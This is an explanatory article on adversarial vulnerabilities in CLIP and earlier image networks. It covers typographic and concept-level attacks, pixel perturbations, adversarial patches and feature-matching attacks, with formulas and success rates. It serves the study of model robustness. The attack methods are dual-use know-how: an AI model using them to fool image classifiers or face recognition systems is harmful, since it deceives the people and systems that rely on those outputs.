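# Adversarial vulnerabilities of high-level semantic representations in deep neural networks

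## What high-level representations are and how CLIP uses them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in January 2021. Given a photograph and a list of possible descriptions, CLIP scores how well each description fits. In March 2021, OpenAI researchers reported that CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple as an iPod when they stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on it. Gizmodo noted that CLIP was more confident in its answer with the label on than without it.

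A person looking at the apple can easily tell the fruit from the label. OpenAI's researchers attributed CLIP's error to how it represents images in its last layers, where internal units respond to ideas such as "finance" or "Spider-Man" in any form, including written words. The same abstraction helps CLIP recognise objects in sketches, cartoons and statues. It may also create a weakness that networks with less abstract representations would not have, but the apple example alone is not enough to show this, because deep networks were easy to fool long before 2021.

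### Layers, neurons and directions

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has about 150,000 of them, three for each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's outputs, using its own weights. Training sets the weights. A layer's outputs for a given image are called its activations, and a neuron is a unit that produces one of them.

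Neurons in early layers typically respond to simple, local features, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers combine edges into textures, and textures into parts such as eyes or wheels. The activations in the last layers, which are the network's high-level representations, depend more on what an image is about than on how it looks.

Some networks form more abstract representations than others. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) compares a neuron from CLIP with one from Inception v1, an older image classifier. The Inception neuron responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them or to text. The CLIP neuron responds to Spider-Man in both photographs and drawings, and also to a picture of the word "spider", which makes it a multimodal neuron.

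Many concepts do not have a neuron of their own. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but they could not find a "San Francisco" neuron. They concluded that the activations probably encoded the information in some other form, perhaps as a direction. If a layer has 2,000 neurons, its activations for one image are 2,000 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 2,000-dimensional space. Each neuron is an axis of this space. A concept may lie along one axis, or along a slanted line that corresponds to a particular weighted mix of many neurons. A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated concepts, in which case it is called polysemantic. Goh and colleagues describe one in Inception v1 that responds to both cars and the heads of cats.

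Researchers look for such directions with a linear probe. They record a network's activations for many labelled images, leave the network unchanged, and train a simple classifier on the recordings. The classifier gives each activation a weight for each category, adds up the weighted values and picks the category with the highest total. If the probe does well, a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, but the network may not use it. Goh and colleagues tried a probe on CLIP that used only about three neurons per category, and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The right category was among the probe's top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which was poor by the standards of 2021 but high for so few neurons per category.

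At the very end, CLIP's image network condenses its activations into a single vector, the embedding. In ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP that Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, describe in some detail, the embedding has 512 numbers. The text network turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, so one can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The measure of comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

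cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

Here v is the image embedding and t is the text embedding. Dividing by their lengths makes the value depend only on their directions. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP also maps pictures of words into this space. Goh and colleagues rendered words as images, ran them through CLIP's image network, and subtracted the average output over many words to remove what all such pictures share (black letters on a white background). The nearest neighbours of "Jesus" then included "Christ", "God" and "Bible". Those of "France" included "Paris", but also "Francis", which is similar mainly in spelling. The image network had learned a good deal about what written words mean, although it had received text only as pixels.

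### How CLIP learns to match images with text

This ability could have come from CLIP's training. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. According to Hessel and colleagues, the developers gathered these by running 500,000 search queries and collecting up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each.

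The method is contrastive training, and it works on one batch of pairs at a time. Take a batch of N images with their N captions. The image network computes N embeddings and the text network another N. The procedure then compares every image with every caption, which gives N² cosine similarities, of which only N belong to true pairs. For image number i, the training loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

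−log [ exp(s · cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)) ]

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch and s is a scale factor. The fraction in brackets is the probability, by the model's scores, that image i belongs with its own caption and not with one of the others. A mirror-image term runs from each caption to all the images. Training adjusts the weights of both networks together to lower the average loss, and as it does so the embeddings of true pairs move closer and those of mismatched pairs move apart. The scale s is itself something the model learns. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, and the code that OpenAI published with the model, OpenAI's *CLIP*, multiplies each cosine by 100.

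Under this procedure, representing anything in a picture that helps identify its caption lowers the loss, whether it is an object, the place, the style of drawing, a famous face or the writing on a sign. A caption for a photograph of a shop, for example, may well repeat the name over the door. Goh and colleagues argue that matching images with text can also lead to abstract visual features. Text networks readily learn features for broad topics, so for the image and text embeddings to match, either the text network must lose those features or the image network must develop visual counterparts. The neurons they found in CLIP look very much like such counterparts.

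After training, CLIP can sort images into categories on which nobody has specifically trained it. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. The user first writes each candidate label as a short sentence, usually "A photo of a" followed by the label, and the text network turns each sentence into an embedding. The image network does the same for the picture. CLIP then takes the cosine between the picture and each sentence, multiplies it by 100, and converts the results into probabilities with a function called softmax. For label number i,

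p(i) = exp(100 · cos(v, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(100 · cos(v, tⱼ))

and the predicted label is the one with the highest probability. The procedure closely resembles a linear probe. A probe also scores an image by a weighted sum, but it learns its weights from labelled pictures, whereas in zero-shot classification the text embeddings serve as the weights. OpenAI reported that CLIP used in this way matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet without any of the 1.28 million labelled examples in the original training data.

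CLIP's probabilities always add up to one across the labels the user supplies. It can return "iPod" or "an apple with a label on it" only if that label is on the list. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Miller Noever (2021) put the word "beetle" over a picture of an apple. Their list had no plain "beetle", and CLIP returned "bee".

### How small a shift decides the label

Hessel and colleagues found that the cosines between CLIP's image and caption embeddings generally run from about 0 to about 0.4, and they never saw a negative one. Even a good match therefore scores well below 1, and the scores of competing labels fall within a narrow range.

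Suppose the user gives CLIP only two labels, "apple" and "iPod". The cosines in this table are illustrative and were not measured on the real apple, but they lie within the range that Hessel and colleagues observed.

| Image | Cosine with "apple" | Cosine with "iPod" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare apple | 0.25 | 0.22 | about 95% apple |
| Apple with the label "iPod" | 0.24 | 0.28 | about 98% iPod |

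For the bare apple, the scaled scores are 25 and 22. The difference is 3, so the odds in favour of "apple" are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. With the label on, the scores are 24 and 28, and the odds are e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1, in favour of "iPod". Each 0.01 of difference between the two cosines multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The label shifts the difference by 0.07 in total, which changes the odds by a factor of roughly 1,100.

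The angle between the image embedding and the text embedding for "iPod" fell from about 77 degrees to about 74. That small change is enough to replace a confident right answer with a confident wrong one. The cosine with "apple" barely moved, so on these numbers the embedding still carries nearly as much evidence of an apple as before, but the classification step returns only the highest-scoring label.

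Real outputs have gaps of the same size. In an example on OpenAI's code page, CLIP gives a picture a probability of 99.3% for "a diagram" and 0.4% for "a dog". The formula implies that the two cosines differ by only about 0.055. In another example, with 100 labels, "snake" receives 65% and "turtle" 12%, which implies a difference of less than 0.02 between their cosines.

A figure such as 98% is therefore weak evidence about the cause of an error. Noever and Miller Noever recorded more than 98% confidence that an apple with the label "bee" was a bee, and this can sound as if the word had blotted out the fruit. It need not have. The scale of 100 turns any modest shift in the embedding into near-certainty, whether the shift comes from a pen or from an invisible change to the pixels. (The scale has no effect on which label wins, only on the margin.)

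### From image patches to an answer

CLIP's image network is either a ResNet or a vision transformer. Goh and colleagues studied a ResNet, which slides small filters across the picture and pools the results at the end. Much of the later work concerns the vision transformer.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. ViT-B/32 uses a seven-by-seven grid of 49 patches and turns each into a vector. The network adds one more position, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and so initially contains no information about it. The vectors then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions. For every position, a head computes how much weight to give each of the others, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the vector at that position. A head might, for example, give most of its weight to patches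 that contain writing. After the last layer, the network keeps only the vector at the class token, and a final multiplication turns it into the embedding.

A word on a label can therefore change CLIP's answer only if some attention head carries information about it to the class token. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that earlier research traced this step to specialised heads in the later layers.

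CLIP can only rank descriptions that a user supplies. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, often contain a CLIP-type image encoder. In a common design, the encoder processes the picture, a small network converts its output into vectors like those the language model uses for words, and the language model treats these vectors as part of the prompt. The language model often receives vectors for individual patches, not just the single embedding, so it has more information than zero-shot classification uses. But it has no other access to the picture. If the encoder represents an apple labelled "iPod" as something close to an iPod, the language model has to identify the apple from that representation.

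### Three ways to alter an image

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that looks like a valid input to a human but is designed to make a model err. An attacker can produce an adversarial image in three main ways, which require very different levels of access to the model.

The oldest and most thoroughly studied attack is the pixel perturbation. The attacker raises or lowers every pixel value slightly, by no more than a set limit (8 on a scale of 0 to 255, say), so that people hardly notice the difference. In a well-known case, such a perturbation led the classifier GoogLeNet to label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. Stanislav Fort applied the technique to CLIP in *Pixels still beat text*. The attacker computes the derivative of the target label's probability with respect to every pixel,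 changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises that probability, and repeats until CLIP's answer changes to the target label. In the apple example, the derivative gives the pixel changes that turn the image embedding towards "iPod" fastest. Fort found it very easy to change CLIP's answers this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Some attacks target the representation instead of the label. In a feature-matching attack, the attacker adjusts the pixels until the picture's internal activations match those of a quite different picture.

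The attacker needs the model's weights to compute these derivatives directly. Wiyatno and colleagues call this a white-box attack, as opposed to a black-box attack, in which the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. An attacker without the weights can use a different model to design the perturbation, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a perturbation designed on one model also fools another. The attacker can also sometimes estimate the derivatives by sending the target model many queries. With or without the weights, the attacker normally has to be able to edit the image file itself.

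An adversarial patch removes that last condition. It is a visible sticker whose pattern a computer has optimised, usually over many pictures and positions, so that a classifier reports the attacker's chosen object whenever the sticker is in view. Goh and colleagues mention toasters as one such object. Designing the patch requires access to the target model or a similar one, as a pixel perturbation does, but using it requires only a printer.

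The attacker can also add ordinary content that anyone would recognise. A typographic attack uses readable but misleading text, like the label on the apple. Concept-level attacks are a broader category that includes any recognisable content, written or pictorial, that the model wrongly associates with another class. For instance, OpenAI's researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs. These attacks require no weights, derivatives or queries. The attacker only has to know or guess that the model responds to such content, and Goh and colleagues remark that a six-year-old could carry out the attack. They also say that, unlike the other attacks, it works only on models with multimodal neurons.

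The usual measure for all these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attacked images for which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. Goh and colleagues do not count an image as a success if the model already put it in the target class before the attack, which is sensible when some labels are easy to confuse.

Researchers have three explanations for why a handwritten label makes CLIP misclassify an apple. OpenAI's team holds that abstraction itself made a new kind of attack possible, because a unit that responds to an idea in any form will also respond when an attacker presents that idea in a misleading form. A rival view is that deep networks have always been vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes, and that a handwritten label is just an easier way to shift the embedding as a pixel perturbation does. A third view is that the error comes from a text-reading pathway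 that engineers can separate from the rest of the network. *Dyslexify* (2025) supports this view by locating the components responsible and suppressing them while the model runs.

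## The view that abstraction opens a new way to attack

OpenAI presented this view in March 2021, in a blog post and in a longer article by Goh and colleagues. In the post, it wrote that CLIP's degree of abstraction had opened a line of attack that it believed "has not manifested in previous systems".

This view makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The historical claim is that nobody could have fooled earlier vision networks in this way. The causal claim is that CLIP makes the mistake because its last layers represent ideas rather than appearances. If CLIP had learned to read in a part of the network that has little to do with its other concepts, the attack would be new, but abstraction would not be the cause. If older networks also linked objects to ideas, abstraction might be the cause of an attack that is not new.

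### From Halle Berry to Spider-Man

Goh and colleagues took their framing from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to help doctors locate the source of their seizures. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures set off a response, and in a later session they showed three to eight versions of each.

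In one patient, a unit in the right hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, to a drawing of her, and to her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. (A unit is one neuron or a few whose signals the researchers cannot separate.) A face and a string of letters have no visual features in common, so the researchers concluded that the unit represented who the person was.

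Such units were rare. Of the 993 that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded, 132 responded to at least one picture, 51 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing, and only eight responded to both a person and that person's name. More recently, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* found a larger share, with 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responding to the matching written name.

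CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to Spider-Man, his alter ego Peter Parker, actual spiders and the word "spider". The finance neuron, number 1330 in the version of CLIP that the team studied most closely, responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". A "yellow" neuron responds to the colour and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

Goh and colleagues examined 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer by hand to find out how typical the neurons described above were. They considered 76% interpretable, judged another 18% to be polysemantic but responsive to separate things that each made sense, and could not explain the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from 64% to 88%. The judgements also relied on the images and words that activated each neuron most strongly, but a neuron can respond more weakly to other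 things.

The team checked a few neurons over their whole range of activation. For a Donald Trump neuron, they gathered about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. Over 90% of the images that activated the neuron more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Photographs of his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly. An East Africa neuron responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium responses mostly tracked the ethnicity of people in the picture. These neurons respond to whatever CLIP associates with a topic, and they respond more strongly when the association is closer. This helps an attacker, because a picture related to money can activate the finance neuron even if it doesn't show a piggy bank.

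Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every size of CLIP they examined. An experimental version trained to predict text word by word, instead of matching images with captions, seemed to have much the same features. The abstraction therefore probably comes from training on images together with text rather than from CLIP's contrastive loss.

Brains may have units as abstract as CLIP's without sharing its weakness, because they use them differently. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a review by Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), describes concept cells as building blocks of memory for past events. A person can presumably recognise an apple without them. CLIP's classifier relies only on the last layers, so anything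 that produces the wrong representation in those layers also produces the wrong classification.

### How one neuron can decide a label

Abstract neurons let a classifier work with very little information. Using only about three neurons per category, Goh and colleagues' probe ranked the right ImageNet category in its top five more than half the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Many of the neurons are shared by groups of categories. A bird neuron counts in favour of bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and a string-instrument neuron counts in favour of violins, cellos and guitars.

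A classifier like this is easy to manipulate because each neuron has a large effect on the result. Suppose a probe classifies images as either "poodle" or "piggy bank", and someone covers a photograph of a poodle with dollar signs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Neuron | Activation, plain photo | Activation with "$$$" | Weight for "poodle" | Weight for "piggy bank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
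| Dogs | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Curly hair | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Finance | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Toys | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Pigs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 |

For the plain photograph, "poodle" scores 4.0 + 3.0 = 7.0, and "piggy bank" scores 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1. With the dollar signs, "poodle" scores 6.4 and "piggy bank" scores 1.5 × 5.0 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 8.3. The finance neuron accounts for almost all of this change. Once its activation passes about 3.7, "piggy bank" scores higher than "poodle", even though the picture contains no toy or pig.

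OpenAI's central argument is that a piggy bank and the typed string "$$$" raise the activation of the same neuron, so a classifier that uses only that activation cannot distinguish between them. OpenAI called this ability to generalise across pictures and symbols a possible "double-edged sword".

Goh and colleagues extended this reasoning to zero-shot classification, where the text embeddings supply the weights. If one ignores where things are in the picture, CLIP's score for an image and a text is approximately

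score(x, t) = xᵀ W t / (|x| |t|)

Here x is the list of activations in the next-to-last layer of the image network, t is the text embedding, and W is a fixed matrix that links every neuron in that layer to every coordinate of t. The form is called bilinear because the top line is linear in each of x and t when the other is fixed.

For a fixed text, such as "a photo of a piggy bank", multiplying W by t gives one weight for each neuron, wₖ, and the numerator becomes the sum of xₖwₖ over all neurons. If dollar signs raise the finance neuron's activation by δ, they add δ times the finance weight to the numerator. This addition is large for "piggy bank", which has a high finance weight, and close to zero for "poodle". The length |x| also changes, but it divides every label's score by the same number, so it cannot change the labels' ranking.

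The formula leaves out the attention layer in CLIP's image network, which sets how much weight the activations for each region of the picture get before the network produces the embedding. The formula would be a good description if the regions were all alike, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is "somewhat extreme". In a photograph of an apple with a paper label on it, the regions differ a great deal. The weight the attention layer gives the label could matter as much as the finance neuron's response to it.

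Goh and colleagues found some direct evidence that single neurons can change CLIP's scores. They used the bilinear form to work out which image neurons contribute to phrases such as "I feel jealous" or "I feel bored". They then ran the network on a blank image, artificially raised the top neuron for each phrase, and confirmed that the score for the matching emotion word went up. A similar test of the dollar-sign attack would hold the finance neuron at its normal level while "$$$" is in the picture and check whether "piggy bank" still ranks first. They did not report such a test, so the attack may also have worked through other neurons.

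### How often the attack works

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was learning to read. When the team discovered that it was using text in pictures to classify them, he proposed attacking it with text. The researchers began with handwritten labels on household objects. These showed that the attack could work but not how often, so they automated the attack.

They took 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, a collection of pictures set aside for testing. They printed eight copies of the same word on every image, always in the same eight positions and the same style of lettering. The classifier got 74.2% of the images right before they added any text.

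In one example, the classifier gave a picture of a chihuahua 17.5% for "Chihuahua" and 14.3% for "Miniature Pinscher", with several other dogs close behind. With "pizza" printed on the picture eight times, the classifier gave 83.7% for "pizza" and 1.5% for "Chihuahua". Its low initial confidence in the breed made its answer easy to change, but a shift this large would have overturned a much more confident answer.

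Success varied a great deal from word to word.

| Printed text | Target category | Pixels changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These four rates are for linear probes. Goh and colleagues also write that their most successful attacks reached 97% with about 7% of the pixels changed. They do not say which word or classifier produced that figure, and it matches none of the four. They also tested zero-shot classification and other words, including "iPod", "rifle" and "pizza", so the 97% must come from one of those other combinations. The relevant figure for the dollar signs, the example on which OpenAI built its explanation, is 36.4%.

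Even that is far above chance, since there are 1,000 categories, and clutter alone would hardly make a classifier choose "piggy bank" for a third of all pictures. But the rates are not those of a typical word, because the researchers looked for texts that worked. They found "shark" by searching ImageNet's category names for short ones that made effective attacks, and the other three by searching CLIP's neurons for ones sensitive to particular text. For example, the neuron behind "piggy bank" also responded to "price" and "cheap", and the one behind "waste container" to "waste" and "garbage".

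The texts chosen by examining neurons are the better evidence for the causal claim. The researchers predicted from the neurons that adding "$$$" to a picture would make the network label it a piggy bank, and it often did. A network that only matched the letters in a picture with the letters in a label would not choose "piggy bank" because of "$$$" or "Siamese cat" because of "meow", so this network must have some link between the text and what the text is about.

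The results also show that the explanation does not fully match the test. The three-neuron probe had the right category among its top five guesses only 56.4% of the time, so it cannot be the classifier that labelled 74.2% of the clean images correctly. The attacked classifier must have used more of CLIP's activations. A single neuron would then normally affect the result less than in the poodle example, and the printed words probably changed the activations of many neurons at once.

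Noever and Miller Noever repeated the attack within weeks and found that details of the lettering mattered. A small "bike" on a picture of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, but a larger "mountain bike" did change it. In one case red letters failed where black ones had worked. Misspelling a word stopped some attacks but not others. They summed up CLIP's behaviour as "read first, look later", but each of these observations comes from one or a few pictures, and in one of their own examples CLIP identified a garden spider with 81% confidence despite the words in the picture.

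Goh and colleagues compared the typographic attack with two earlier attacks that also work on physical objects: the adversarial patch and a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistakes for a rifle from every angle. They judged their own attack weaker because it needs a model with multimodal neurons, but stronger because anyone with a pen can carry it out. They considered their success rates competitive with those of the adversarial patch, but noted that the experiments used different models, so the rates are little evidence of which attack is more powerful.

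### The comparison with the Stroop effect

Words can distract people too. In the Stroop test, which the psychologist J. R. Stroop described in 1935, a person sees a colour word such as "red" in blue ink and has to name the ink. People respond more slowly and make more mistakes than when the word and the ink agree. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the same kind of picture and tested it with zero-shot classification, using the prompt "my favorite word, written in the color" followed by each colour name. CLIP made many errors. The researchers remarked that CLIP, unlike a person, cannot slow down when the task gets harder.

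They gave no figures, but others have since measured the effect. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) tested CLIP on colour words shown on a white background in many fonts, sizes and positions. CLIP gave the colour of the letters 16.7% of the time and the colour named by the word 81.1% of the time. They also tried five prompts on harder images with a coloured background. With the 2021 prompt, CLIP gave the colour named by the word 61.0% of the time, the background colour 37.0% and the letter colour 2.0%. Their best prompt raised the figure for letter colour only to 2.4%. The odd wording of the 2021 prompt therefore did not cause CLIP's errors.

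In *CogBattery* (2026), which compares people with language models on psychological tests, human accuracy fell only from 97.6% when word and colour agreed to 92.5% when they conflicted. CLIP errs in the same direction as people, but far more often. The resemblance helps describe the attack, but it is only weak evidence that the two kinds of error have the same cause.

A word could mislead CLIP through its meaning or just by filling the picture with letters. To separate these possibilities, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, made 90 pictures of colour words printed in a conflicting ink colour. Choosing from ten descriptions each time, CLIP identified the text correctly in 97.8% of the pictures but the ink colour in only 20%. The researchers then replaced the colour words with scrambled ones such as "GRIV",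 keeping the font, size, position and ink the same, and CLIP matched the ink about 78% of the time. CLIP was therefore misled by recognising a colour word, not by the letters alone, which fits OpenAI's account well.

The next experiment by Teker and colleagues fits this view less well. They estimated the pattern that each word and each ink colour produces in CLIP's embedding. The patterns for words were about twice as strong as those for ink (an average length of 6.36 against 2.99). The ink patterns were also similar to one another (an average cosine of 0.79), which makes red ink and blue ink hard to tell apart. When they subtracted one word's pattern from an embedding and added another's, CLIP's preference switched in every case. Doing the same with ink colours worked in only 36.7% of cases. They caution that their method may miss colour information that is spread more widely through the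 embedding. If the result holds, though, the word prevails because CLIP represents it more strongly than the colour, and such an imbalance could exist in a network with no multimodal neurons.

Individual neurons show a similar pattern. Arias and colleagues sorted the neurons in CLIP's image network by what activated them in the Stroop pictures. Neurons that responded to one particular colour word, whatever its ink, became more common towards the deeper layers. Neurons that responded to a colour in every form, as letters, background or written word, were fewer and appeared in shallower layers. Arias and colleagues suggest that these multimodal neurons could be the key to a proper understanding of colour. On that view CLIP fails the test because it has too few of them, whereas Goh and colleagues blame such neurons for the attack. The Stroop test may be a poor model of the dog and the piggy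 bank. To name the ink, a network must separate the word from the colour, and a neuron that merges the two doesn't help. But the errors on this test seem to come more from the many neurons that respond only to words.

Text does not always override other visual cues, either. When Teker and colleagues generated more realistic pictures, CLIP relied on the text of a red "EXIT" sign but on the colour of a green "STOP" sign.

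The remark that CLIP cannot slow down applies less well to vision-language models, which produce an answer word by word. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) argues that more computation helps these models handle conflicts. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, found that 12 of 13 such models did better on a conflicting picture when the previous one had also been conflicting, a pattern psychologists also see in people. When Teker and colleagues varied the wording of their request for the ink colour, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, ranged from 24% to 97%. The high accuracy with the best wording shows that the written word had not erased the colour information.

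### Whether the attack is new, and whether abstraction causes it

From the start, OpenAI hedged its claim that the attack was new, writing that its researchers "believe" it had not appeared in earlier systems. They noted that the last layers of many deep networks consist largely of high-level abstractions, and that CLIP differs by "a matter of degree". Goh and colleagues added that earlier models might contain undiscovered multimodal neurons. They had compared CLIP's Spider-Man neuron with a single face neuron from Inception v1. The comparison shows that the two networks can differ, but it was not a search of Inception v1 for multimodal neurons.

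These hedges change what the claim means. If abstraction is a matter of degree, there is no reason to expect a sharp line between networks that an attacker can fool with concepts and those that an attacker can't. The claim then becomes that CLIP was the first network abstract enough for the attack to work with pen and paper. Noever and Miller Noever offer a little support for this. They ran ResNeXt, an ordinary image classifier, on some of the same pictures as CLIP. When the picture contained the word "spider", ResNeXt responded to the shapes of the letters and suggested things like sunglasses, with low confidence. The writing confused it, but an attacker could not have used the word's meaning to choose the wrong answer.

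The best evidence for the causal claim is that Goh and colleagues found working attacks by looking at neurons, and that some of the texts they used were associated with the target class rather than naming it. But CLIP's last layers contain more than concepts, which counts against the claim. The team found neurons that respond to spelling, such as one for words ending in "-ing", and others that respond to how an image was drawn or photographed. They also found that, with CLIP's vectors for pictures of the words, sums such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave "queen" in some cases if they masked the spelling neurons. Spelling and meaning are therefore at least partly separate in the last layer.

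This weakens the argument that abstraction hides the difference between a china pig and three typed characters. The finance neuron does not distinguish them, but other neurons may. A classifier could learn to discount the finance neuron whenever the neurons for text are active, and if existing classifiers do not, the vulnerability is partly due to the classifiers. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to have had a similar view. Kahn (2021), in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you*, reports that Sutskever expected a relatively small number of extra training examples to break such inappropriate associations. If he was right, a network could lose this weakness and keep its abstract concepts. Four years later, *SCAM* (2025), an evaluation of typographic attacks under real-world conditions, still found significant drops in accuracy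 in CLIP-type encoders and the vision-language models that contain them.

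## The view that this is the old weakness of deep networks

In 2013, long before CLIP, Sutskever and six other researchers described how an almost invisible change to a picture could make a deep network misclassify it. On the rival view, the same weakness explains why CLIP mistook an apple with an "iPod" label for an iPod. Researchers could already produce almost any activity they wanted in a network's last layers years before any network linked piggy banks with dollar signs.

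### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a picture x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label ℓ, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it. They did this by minimising

c · |r| + loss(x + r, ℓ)

Here |r| is the size of the change, and the loss is large when the network assigns ℓ a low probability. The constant c sets the penalty on large changes. The altered pictures looked the same as the originals. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures, so the errors were not accidents of one network's training.

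Szegedy and colleagues also compared the pictures that most strongly activated a single high-level neuron with those that scored highest on a random weighted mix of such neurons. The second group seemed to have as much in common as the first, which suggests that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons. OpenAI's explanation relies heavily on single neurons, but a network without a finance neuron could still have a direction in that space that represents finance. An attacker who can compute derivatives can alter a picture to move its activations in that direction.

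This attack only had to change the label, though. Many different activations lead to the same label, so the network might have kept a good representation of the object and misclassified it only at the last step.

### Copying another picture's representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked the representation directly. Their feature-matching attack, which they first made public in November 2015, starts with a source image I_s and a guide image I_g that shows something else. If φₖ(I) stands for the activations at layer k, the attack searches for the image I that solves

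minimise ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(I_g)‖² subject to ‖I − I_s‖∞ < δ

The first part of the formula is the squared distance between the altered image's activations and the guide's. The second part keeps every pixel within δ of its value in the source, where δ is usually 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The formula contains no label. In one example, the source was a picture of a car and the guide was a picture of a dog. The altered image still looked like the car, but its activations were almost identical to the dog picture's.

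Sabour and colleagues also checked the labels, altering the source image in 100 random pairs using the second-to-last layer of Caffenet, an image classifier of the time. The network never gave an altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. In 71% to 91% of cases, depending on the network, the three training images closest to the altered image were exactly the three closest to the guide. By these measures, the altered images had representations like those of ordinary images of what the guide showed. Images from the 2013 kind of attack fitted in less well among their neighbours.

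The researchers then repeated the attack on untrained versions of Caffenet with random weights. The numbers below are for δ = 10. They give the remaining distance between the altered image and the guide as a share of the original distance between source and guide, so 0 would be a perfect copy.

| Layer | Trained network | Random weights, orthonormal | Random weights, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
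| Second-to-last layer | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Orthonormal weights are random weights arranged so that no two sets of them overlap. The late layer was far easier to steer than the early one, and it was just as easy to steer in one of the random networks as in the trained one. Nothing in a random network stands for a dog or a car, so abstraction cannot explain why its late layers are so easy to steer. This is probably the best evidence for the rival view, but it doesn't settle the matter, because copying activations in a random network is not the same as mistaking one object for another. Training gives positions in the last layer their meaning, and an attacker who wants to choose a position by its meaning needs a trained network.

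The attack had limits. On average, 54% of the images designed on one network also fooled another, but the second network usually did not give them the guide's label. Hand-drawn characters and low-resolution pictures sometimes needed changes so large that traces of the guide were visible.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, made the method cheaper and more general. The target no longer has to come from a guide image and can be any list of activations t. At each step, their algorithm computes the gradient

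∇ₓ ½ ‖t − f⁽ˡ⁾(x)‖²

where f⁽ˡ⁾(x) is the activation of layer l for picture x. It scales the gradient so that no pixel moves by more than one unit, subtracts it from the picture, and repeats until the activations are close enough to t.

Rozsa and colleagues attacked a face recognition system that stored an average activation vector for each of 2,622 people. The system accepted a new photograph as one of them if the cosine distance to that person's vector was small enough. CLIP's zero-shot classification works in much the same way, except that its stored vectors come from sentences. The researchers altered photographs of twelve celebrities to try to pass each one off as every other person in the system. Every attempt succeeded, with both cosine and Euclidean distance. Against the full classifier built on the same network, about 98% succeeded, and the changes to the pictures were slightly easier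 to see.

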